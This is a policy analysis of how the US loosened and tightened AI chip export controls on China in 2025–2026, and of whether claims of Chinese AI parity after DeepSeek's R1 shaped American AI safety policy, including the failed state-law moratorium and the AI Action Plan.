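The US government told Nvidia on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government's stated worry was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to the Nvidia regulatory filing quoted in TipRanks' *Nvidia sees Q1 charges of $5.5B due to H20 products* (2025). The restriction also covered the MI308 chip from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, as Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

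Nvidia (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement, and then being unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Without the restriction, the H20 would have brought in about 15% of the company's revenue for the quarter. Nvidia therefore had a strong reason to lobby, regardless of what anyone in Washington thought of DeepSeek.

In May, the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, objecting that it stifled innovation, was too complex and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* explains that the rule would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips and imposed the first export controls on model weights. The department's objections concerned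 American companies and friendly governments, and Oracle had made similar complaints before R1 existed. On the day of the announcement, however, the department also warned companies everywhere against using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, so officials evidently took Huawei seriously as a competitor by then.

Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had assured it of licences to sell its H20 chip to China again. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had met Trump only days earlier. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025). China had stopped exporting rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, in retaliation for Trump's tariffs. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", the sites of trade talks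 in May and June. A month earlier he had denied to Congress that the London agreement was a "quid pro quo", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

Lutnick also defended the sale on its merits. In Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia's 4th best AI* (2025), he says that the H20 is Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that America wants China to keep using the American "technology stack", meaning American chips and the software written for them. He said more bluntly in the same period that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted".

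In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Bessent defended the arrangement by saying he did not want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Fortune (2025) judged that Chinese pressure over rare earths had probably helped reopen the market.

Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December. In a post quoted in Capacity's *Trump approves Nvidia’s H200 AI chip sales to China* (2025), he promised sales to approved customers "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security". He said he had told Xi Jinping, who responded positively. The government would take 25%. According to a news report on LexisNexis, Trump still refused to allow exports of Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips, and officials saw the H200 as a compromise between exporting Blackwell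 chips and exporting none. They thought selling China no American chips would help Huawei.

| Decision in 2025 | Direction | Main stated reason | Parity claim linked to it | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 licence requirement, April | Tighter | Use in a Chinese supercomputer | None | Leverage in trade talks |
| End of AI Diffusion Rule, May | Looser for other countries, stricter on Huawei chips | Cost to innovation and diplomacy | None in the stated grounds; Sacks later cited Huawei's progress | Industry objections |
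| Return of H20 sales, July | Looser | Rare-earth deal; keep China on American technology | Sacks had said that Chinese models were only months behind | Nvidia's lobbying |
| Revenue share, August | Looser, for a fee | Stop Huawei setting the standard | None | Revenue; rare earths |
| H200 approval, December | Looser | Compromise that protects security and limits Huawei | Huawei's systems comparable to Nvidia's, from an unnamed source | Nvidia's lobbying; revenue; relations with Xi |

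The rare-earths explanation is strongest for July, because two cabinet members said on the record that the H20 had been part of the bargain. It is less certain for April. Bessent's remark shows that the administration used the restriction in the talks, but it could have imposed it over supercomputer concerns and recognized its bargaining value later.

Lobbying is harder to weigh. DW notes that Huang had long pressed the White House to reverse the Biden-era restrictions. But he was already doing so when the government banned the H20, so his efforts alone cannot explain the change in policy. Revenue is the weakest of the three explanations. If Nvidia had kept selling H20s at the rate it expected in early 2025, the government's 15% share would have been about $1.1 billion a quarter, which is trivial next to its annual spending of around $7 trillion. The fee may have mattered more as a way for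 Trump to present the sales as a good deal.

A former diplomat quoted in Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China* gives a more general explanation, that Trump wanted opportunities for American business and to avoid conflict with Beijing. This would account for the July, August and December decisions without assuming any belief about Chinese AI.

### R1 as an argument for both policies

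At first, politicians, including John Moolenaar, Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley, mostly used R1 to demand stricter controls. Mintz reported that some leading American AI companies also backed tighter controls after R1. The first major chip decision that followed tightened controls on the H20.

Alarm about R1 can help explain why Washington paid attention to chips, but it cannot by itself explain which way the rules moved. Two officials might agree on how good R1 was and still disagree about whether Chinese companies could manage without American chips.

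The timing also counts against a simple link between model parity and looser rules. China's lag can be measured by the age of the latest American record that a Chinese model had matched on Epoch AI's index. This lag was 209 days on 9 April, when the government restricted the H20, and 209 days again on 14 July, when Nvidia announced the chip's return. By the H200 announcement it had grown to about eight months. Officials may have still believed what they had heard in January. But if a belief in model parity had driven the decisions, the rules would probably have loosened while that belief was fresh and tightened as evidence of a gap came in. Instead, the government tightened the rules in April and loosened them later in the year.

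### Sacks on models and chips

David Sacks distinguished parity in models from parity in chips more carefully than most officials did. In June 2025 he repeated his estimate that Chinese models were three to six months behind and said Chinese chip design was at most two years behind. He used the short gap in models to argue against strict controls. According to The Japan Times, he said R1 showed that China could still advance with the controls in place. This is the clearest public link between a claim about Chinese models and the case for looser rules, and he made it a month before H20 sales resumed.

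Most of his argument was about markets outside China. He argued that countries such as Malaysia would turn to Huawei if American rules made chips hard to buy. Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* quotes him imagining Americans looking back and saying, "All of a sudden, Huawei is everywhere." According to TrendForce, he also thought fears of smuggling were overstated, since AI servers come in racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons. TrendForce also reports that he considered the ban on selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines the most important control.

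This reasoning holds even if Huawei's chips are worse than Nvidia's, as long as they are good enough and Huawei has some to spare. A Malaysian company that cannot get the best chip will buy the second-best, even if its design is two years older. In the same interview, Sacks said that "the leading American semiconductor should not go to China". He was defending looser sales to the rest of the world, so his June argument supports the end of the AI Diffusion Rule much better than the H200 decision.

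### Huawei's hardware and the H200 decision

The best evidence that a parity claim influenced a chip decision comes from Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025), which reported that Trump concluded that selling the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the Chinese market in order to overwhelm Huawei.

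Bloomberg's account of Trump's reasoning rests on one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* reports much the same thing but appears to rely on the same source. Someone close to the decision might also want to present it as the product of a careful technical assessment. In its statement to Bloomberg, the White House mentioned only keeping American technology dominant without compromising security.

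The comparison was between whole systems. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* describes Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei presents it as a competitor to Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which has 72 Blackwell processors, so Huawei needs more than five times as many chips to compete with one Nvidia system. The Huawei system also uses a lot of electricity. It can still be excellent, and the electricity use may not matter much in a country with plenty of power, but how much it adds to China's computing power depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

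The officials reportedly expected Huawei to be able to produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Bloomberg had separately reported that Huawei was preparing to make 600,000. At 384 chips per system, 600,000 would fill about 1,560 systems, and three million would fill about 7,800.

This disagreement matters because it determines what an exported H200 does. Suppose that Chinese companies want 300 units of computing power in a year, that they buy American chips first when they can, and that Washington lets them have 100 units:

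| Units Huawei can make | China's total without American chips | Total with them | Added by exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 160 | 100 |
| 250 | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Selling the H200 makes most sense in the bottom row, where the exports take a third of Huawei's sales and give China no extra computing power. In the top row, Huawei still sells everything it makes, so every American chip adds to China's computing power. An official who put Huawei's output at "a few million" would place China near the bottom of the table, and one who put it at 600,000 would place China nearer the top. An exaggerated estimate of Huawei's output could therefore make a harmful sale look harmless, even if nobody had exaggerated what DeepSeek's models could do.

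Much of the public evidence suggested that Chinese companies were short of chips. In May 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources "the most severe problem", according to testimony by Gregory Allen quoted in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025). In July, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which opposed H20 sales to China, told Lutnick that even the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. That claim depends on which products are compared, since CloudMatrix reportedly beat Nvidia's products for the Chinese market when running DeepSeek's models. In August, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Ascend chips.

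Later licence applications support the same reading. By May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. Applications are not firm orders, and suppliers may have asked for more than they expected to get. But they still suggest a lot of demand for foreign chips, despite claims that Huawei could supply the Chinese market by itself.

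Albergotti reports that some people in the White House believed the controls had "more or less failed". He also mentions Huawei's rapid progress and the "world class" models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but he gives these as his own background and does not attribute them to the officials. It is plausible that R1 helped persuade them, but nothing in the reporting shows that the decision would have been different without it.

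Albergotti also gives a simpler reason why the United States moved from offering the H20 to offering the stronger H200. China had told its companies to stop buying H20s, citing security concerns, and the White House hoped the H200 would be good enough for Beijing to accept.

### What officials believed

Officials described China's position in very different ways within a few months:

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
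|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | David Sacks | Chinese models three to six months behind, chips at most two years |
| 30 September 2025 | Howard Lutnick | DeepSeek "trailing far behind" |
| December 2025 | Unnamed source on Trump's reasoning | Huawei's systems comparable to Nvidia's |
| 13 January 2026 | Donald Trump | America leading "by a tremendous amount" |
| 21 January 2026 | David Sacks | American models and chips better |
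| 21 January 2026 | Donald Trump | America leading "by a lot" |

Lutnick made his remark when NIST, part of his department, published CAISI's study of DeepSeek. Trump approved H200 sales about ten weeks later. The remark and the approval don't necessarily conflict, because Lutnick was talking about models and Bloomberg's source about chips. Someone could believe that Huawei had caught up in hardware while DeepSeek had fallen behind in software. But no official seems to have publicly put forward both views together, and anyone who held both would have to explain why Chinese developers blamed their lag on a shortage of chips.

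Trump's statements are harder to reconcile with the idea that three years of controls had failed. Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI*, reports that Trump told CBS on 13 January that America was leading "by a tremendous amount", and that his administration cleared the H200 for export with conditions the same day. Tuquero rated Trump's claim half true because most of the experts and executives she cited put Chinese models only months behind.

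Administration officials seem to have changed some of their arguments to suit the policy they were defending. In June 2025, Bessent told Congress that the administration had been tough on China and cited its restriction of the H20, "a very upper-end chip". In July, Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by describing it as not even Nvidia's third best chip, although the chip had not changed. Lutnick had said at his confirmation hearing that the United States must stop China from "using our tools to compete with us", a promise that the House committee quoted in its letter to him.

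Sacks is more likely to have believed what he said, so if he was wrong about Huawei, it was probably an honest mistake. He said in June 2025 that America was narrowly ahead, and in January 2026 he still put it in the lead while crediting China with advantages such as power generation. He also acknowledged problems with his own policy. Days after the H200 announcement, he said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips," and he was no longer sure that the strategy of challenging Huawei in China would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

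Trump allowed H200 sales to China but continued to withhold Blackwell chips. If he had thought Huawei could match Nvidia's best chips, withholding Blackwell would have achieved very little and cost Nvidia a great deal. His officials acted as though Huawei was close enough to Nvidia to make the H200 safe to sell, but far enough behind to make Blackwell worth protecting. That implies partial parity in chips, which is a very different claim from R1 having equalled o1.

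### Selling chips from a position of strength

The administration's best public argument for exports assumed that America was ahead. Financial News reports that Lutnick credited Trump with the idea of selling China chips one step better than it could make itself. Chinese developers would then keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei would lose sales and experience, and Americans would retain the best hardware. Sacks compared American AI to the dollar, which gives the United States influence because many other countries use it.

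Aides described the H200 policy as preserving a lead of about 18 months for American buyers, according to Outlook Business. Sacks estimated that Huawei was at most two years behind. If both figures measured the same thing, the H200 would be up to six months ahead of Huawei's chips, which is roughly the "one step" that Lutnick described. But the White House had put the Chinese chip lag at one to two years. If the lag was only one year, the H200 would be six months behind what Huawei could already make, and few Chinese companies would have needed it.

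Under Lutnick's rule, overrating Huawei's chips could also do damage even if no one doubted the American lead. The better officials think Huawei's chips are, the better the chips they will agree to sell, so if they overrate Huawei by one generation, they will export chips that are a generation too good.

At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States but still warned against selling it Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that Nvidia's chips were so good that China would probably overtake America if it could buy them freely. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Tuquero that selling H200s erodes the American advantage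 in chips, which he thought was becoming more valuable as companies trained larger models.

Both sides of the H200 debate mostly agreed that America led, but they disagreed about what the lead depended on. Supporters of the sales thought it depended on the rest of the world building on American technology, while opponents thought it depended on China having less computing power. A practical weakness in the supporters' argument is that Beijing can refuse to let its companies become "addicted" to American technology. Albergotti, who is sceptical of the controls' long-term value, thinks China will seek self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, which would mean that neither the controls nor chip sales will prevent it.

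Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 on 21 January to advance his bill requiring licences for exports of certain chips, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The committee also voted 47 to 0 to commission a report on China's AI capabilities. In April, after a classified briefing by the CIA, the NSA and two government departments, Mast and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that the controls had strengthened America's advantage (*Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Their statement does not prove that the intelligence agencies agreed, because it gives the chairmen's own conclusion and Mast already supported tighter rules.

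### What the reversals produced

The Commerce Department put the H200 decision into effect in January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such exports, and now it would consider each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- sales to China could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers
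- shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States
- Chinese buyers had to follow export compliance procedures
- independent testers in the United States had to check the chips
- chips that passed through the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Three unnamed people later said he had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

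The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November that the department had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips by 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the number requested. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* shows that Tencent got permission to buy all 150,000 chips it wanted, while Alibaba got 75,000 out of about 950,000. More than 30% of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, although three of them were not on its list when the department approved their licences.

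The US had approved H200 exports to China, but on 14 July 2026 Kessler told a House committee, "There have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Seven months after Trump's announcement, the most important loosening of the controls had therefore given Chinese companies almost no additional computing power.

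Beijing was partly responsible, because it restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. The restrictions are hard to reconcile with the hope that one better American chip would keep China dependent. They are also poor evidence that Huawei had caught up, since a government may protect an industry because its products are not yet good enough to win customers without help.

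Sales picked up after Kessler's testimony. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China in the three months to 25 October, according to Mathur (2026) in *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*. That was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for the quarter, and only about half of what it had earned from H20s in the ten weeks before the April 2025 restriction.

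In November, Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and needed Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report that Financial Express cites. The approvals and the policy still stood. Days later, after the administration had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting the newest American chips abroad, Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

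## Whether parity claims fed racing rhetoric and weakened safety rules

Critics of the AI race also blame exaggerated claims about China for the weakening of American safety rules. In 2025 the federal government dropped its main safety requirements for AI developers, took the word "safety" out of the name of its testing institute and tried to stop states from regulating AI. Officials often defended these steps by saying the United States was in a race. If claims of parity were responsible, the steps should have come after R1, and the officials who took them should have mentioned DeepSeek or a shrinking American lead.

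### Before the alarm

American officials described AI as an international contest long before R1. Trump titled his first executive order on AI, in February 2019, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". By 2024, a commission that advises Congress was calling for an AI program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

Trump also decided to revoke Biden's AI order long before DeepSeek released R1. The order, which Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel it, and Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform. They argued that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and did not mention China in that passage.

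Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, including Biden's AI order. Trump's stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, not China or AI. Three days later, in the order that commissioned the AI Action Plan, the White House told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "global AI dominance". Trump was thus already using "dominance", a stronger word than the "leadership" of 2019, four days before the market fell.

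After Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order, Republicans used R1 to justify the decision. Ted Cruz told reporters that Biden's AI policies had "impeded" American leadership, according to Bloomberg Government. The order's reporting requirement is a poor example of such an impediment. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and an American company could have used 30 times as much computing power without having to report its model.

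### What officials cited

In the last days of January, it was unclear whether R1 would help the case for deregulation. Mintz thought R1 called Trump's hands-off approach into question because it strengthened those in the White House who wanted to restrict what American technology companies could export. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the House AI task force, asked for clarity for companies, which could have meant new federal standards. But deregulation was already Trump's policy, and his first response to R1 included a plan to "unleash" American technology companies, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China*.

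Eight texts from 2025 show that officials rarely used DeepSeek to justify their decisions. They include a speech by Vice President JD Vance at an AI summit in Paris, a letter from OpenAI to the White House, and Howard Lutnick's statement renaming the AI Safety Institute as CAISI.

| Date in 2025 | Text | DeepSeek cited | American lead | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Order revoking Biden's AI order | No | Not discussed | None |
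| 23 January | Order commissioning the Action Plan | No | America "long" at the forefront | None named |
| 11 February | Vance's Paris speech | Not in his case against regulation | America is "the leader" | Authoritarian regimes |
| 13 March | OpenAI's letter | Yes | "Not wide and is narrowing" | China |
| 3 June | Lutnick's statement on CAISI | No | Not discussed | "Adversary" AI systems |
| 10 June | David Sacks's speech | Not in the reported remarks | Three to six months | China |
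| 23 July | AI Action Plan | No | America leads | China and other adversaries |
| 11 December | Order against state AI laws | No | No estimate | Unnamed adversaries |

Only OpenAI and Sacks argued from a narrow lead. The others referred to competition in general or did not mention it.

Two weeks after the market fell, with the alarm still fresh, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). But the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) shows that he based his argument on American strength. He said the United States had everything it needed, from chip design to algorithms, and credited this partly to its "open regulatory environment". His examples of bad regulation were European, including the EU's data protection law, which he said burdened small firms with endless compliance costs.

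Later in the speech, Vance accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. This complaint was about how they use AI and would have applied equally if their models had been years behind. In *Emergency blog post*, policy researcher Miles Brundage found little surprising in the speech's main themes and described the warning against overregulation as roughly what people had expected.

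The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), has the strongest racing language of any official text that year. It opens by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance", which it compares to the space race, and it quotes Vance's Paris speech in its case against regulation. The plan concedes that China has built up its electricity grid while American capacity stagnated, and that adversaries have collected more scientific data. It makes no such concession about models, where it calls America the global leader.

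Sacks, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, signed the plan's introduction. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, the company behind the "AI War" advertisement of that January. The Diplomat notes that Scale had received nearly $250 million in Pentagon contracts. So at least one official responsible for the plan came from a company that was promoting the race before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

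### OpenAI's letter

The White House asked the public for ideas for the Action Plan, and OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March that "DeepSeek shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It did not say that China had caught up, and it described R1's reasoning as "at best on par with several US models".

The claim that the lead was narrowing was fair if measured against the previous year. The lag on Epoch AI's index was about six months at the time, well below its May 2024 peak, but it had grown by almost two months since R1's release.

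OpenAI's main regulatory proposal was preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Companies that volunteered to work with the federal government would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, such as those in California's failed SB 1047. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. It argued that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the laws would slow only the American companies.

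How much a delay matters depends on the size of the American lead. If state testing rules delayed every American release by a month, a two-year lead would shrink to 23 months and a six-month lead to five. China would move ahead only if the two countries were already level, or nearly so. An exaggerated claim of parity therefore makes safety rules look much more damaging than an accurate estimate of a few months' lead does. OpenAI did not estimate how long state laws would delay releases. Some of these laws might cause no delay, since a company can publish a safety policy without holding back a product.

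OpenAI had wanted most of this before R1, and DeepSeek gave it a vivid new argument for it. OpenAI told the White House that its copyright proposal updated its *Economic Blueprint* and that its other proposals were derived from it. It had first published the Blueprint a week before R1 came out. It had also opposed SB 1047 in 2024.

The effect of OpenAI's letter is hard to judge, since it was one of more than 10,000 comments the White House (2025) received on the plan. Still, some of its ideas resemble what the government did next. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single point of contact for companies, and it wanted the government to test foreign models for back doors (hidden ways to control or misuse them). The government gave CAISI both tasks in June.

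### Sacks's speech of 10 June

Sacks made the clearest direct link between China's progress and American regulation at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. Alper (2025) reports in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* that he called the AI contest "a very close race", put China perhaps three to six months behind and warned that excessive regulation could damage American innovation. He was particularly worried about the states. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* quotes him as fearing a trajectory "where fear could overtake opportunity" and cripple the industry's progress.

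In the speech, a White House adviser used the closeness of the race to argue for fewer rules. The adviser spoke five days after a Senate committee published its plan to stop states from regulating AI, and three weeks before the Senate voted on it.

However, Sacks's estimate was about right for June, judging by Epoch's index. Critics say exaggeration distorted policy, but in the best available example the official used a roughly accurate figure. One can still object to the inference he drew from it, since a lead of several months leaves some room for testing. But that dispute is about how much risk to accept for speed, and better measurements of Chinese models would not have settled it.

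Sacks did not come to this view because of the estimate, either. He had already defended the end of Biden's safety rules in January, as soon as R1 became news.

### The moratorium on state laws

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in May, as part of Trump's budget bill. Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where his committee tied a ten-year pause to $500 million in federal broadband money. The moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. WPLN reported that supporters of the moratorium said, among other things, that it would help American firms compete with China.

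Much of the opposition came from Trump's own party. Most Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium, according to PBS, and so did parents whose children had died as a result of online harm. More than 260 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, said the provision could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk.

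Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reports that Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Blackburn then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it, according to Inside Privacy.

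Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed, and he claimed the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stood by it.

Even so, the vote, in which all 100 senators took part, is strong evidence against the idea that alarm about China dictated policy. John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the leaders of the two parties, had both called R1 a wake-up call, yet both voted to leave the states free to regulate. The objections that defeated the moratorium concerned children, artists and states' rights, and a senator could hold them regardless of his or her view of DeepSeek. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, said the vote would help Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership".

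After an attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed later in the year, Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not cancel any state law by itself, and OpenAI had acknowledged in March that preemption would take an act of Congress.

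Trump justified the order by saying that the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, but he did not say how close they were. By then Chinese models were further behind on Epoch's index than they had been in January. Three days before signing the order, Trump had agreed to let China buy H200 chips. His administration argued that those sales would help the United States stay dominant, so the two decisions do not strictly contradict each other. But a president who thought China was about to overtake the United States would have had good reason to hesitate before allowing the sales.

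### The rules that survived

When Lutnick announced the change from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI, he attacked past policy, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). Carvao (2025), a critic at Harvard, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

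The practical change was smaller. CAISI would still sign voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for risks in computer security, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to evaluate adversaries' models and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. FedScoop judged that its main role was more or less the same. The old institute had also relied on voluntary agreements, so the new name did not free any company from a legal duty.

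The Action Plan pushed in both directions. Its full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), tells agencies to look for rules they can repeal and to consider a state's AI laws when they award AI funding. It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's earlier investigations, in case they burden AI innovation. Yet it accepts that states may pass "prudent laws", and many of its recommendations would be familiar to people who work on AI safety:

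- tests of frontier models for help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- research into how models work internally and how people can control them
- preparation for AI failures that affect critical services
- a requirement that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, with enforcement in place of voluntary promises.

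The plan argues for testing on the grounds that America leads, so the dangers found in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future". This argument holds only if America's lead over China is real but short. The plan, which Sacks signed in July, thus treats a short lead as a reason to test more, though in June he had treated it as a reason to regulate less. A belief that China is close behind does not by itself settle whether a government should weaken its safety policy.

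After the Senate vote, nearly 100 state AI laws remained in force and almost 1,000 bills were pending, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Many had little to do with the most powerful models. Cantwell cited laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles.

Two of the new state laws did concern frontier models. In September 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December, after Trump issued his order against state regulation. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, four months before R1. Opponents of that bill had already warned that it would help China, but the warning did not prevent the weaker SB 53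 from passing after R1.

Some safety rules therefore weakened in 2025 while others became stricter. Developers no longer had to report their tests to the federal government, but they gained new duties to California and, from 2027, to New York.

### Three explanations

The record fits poorly with the idea that claims of parity caused the change in safety policy. Trump revoked Biden's order before the alarm over parity began. Official texts did not cite parity as a reason for the change, and either described America as the leader or did not address who was ahead. Pressure for deregulation also did not ease as the gap widened, since Trump issued his order against state laws when Chinese models were further behind than in January.

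Parity claims most plausibly had a causal role in the campaign to override state AI laws. Neither the Republican platform nor the January orders had proposed it, and it took shape in Congress within four months of R1. Supporters talked about China, but companies also faced a growing number of state AI bills. OpenAI counted 781 in March, and there were more than 1,000 by July. That gave companies enough reason to want a single national rule, even without parity claims.

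If R1 instead gave people an argument for a change they already wanted, we would expect them to ask for much the same policies before and after its release, with DeepSeek added to their reasons. This fits OpenAI and Sacks very well. It also explains why DeepSeek appears in lobbying and speeches, where people are trying to persuade, and hardly ever in the orders themselves. On this account, the alarm fed existing racing rhetoric by giving its users a recent and memorable example.

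The remaining possibility is that R1 made little difference. Even without it, Trump would have revoked Biden's order, Vance would probably have attacked European regulation, and Lutnick would probably have renamed the AI Safety Institute. This account is compatible with the previous one, because people can use an argument often and persuade almost nobody. The one time every senator had to vote, on the moratorium, they rejected it despite the argument about competition with China.

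The lack of parity claims in official texts is only limited evidence that such claims didn't influence policy. A president who wants to sound strong will not sign a document saying that a rival has nearly caught up, whatever his advisers tell him. Sacks signed the Action Plan six weeks after publicly estimating that China was three to six months behind, but the plan contains no such figure. Some of the others who wrote it may also have believed that the US lead was narrow and given that belief more weight than the text suggests.

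The evidence suggests that R1 supplied an argument in the debate over safety rules, but there is little sign that this argument decided any major question about them in 2025. The dates rule out R1 as a cause of the revocation of Biden's order, but not as a cause of the campaign against state laws. Records of how the House came to write the moratorium could still show that DeepSeek mattered more than the public debate implies.
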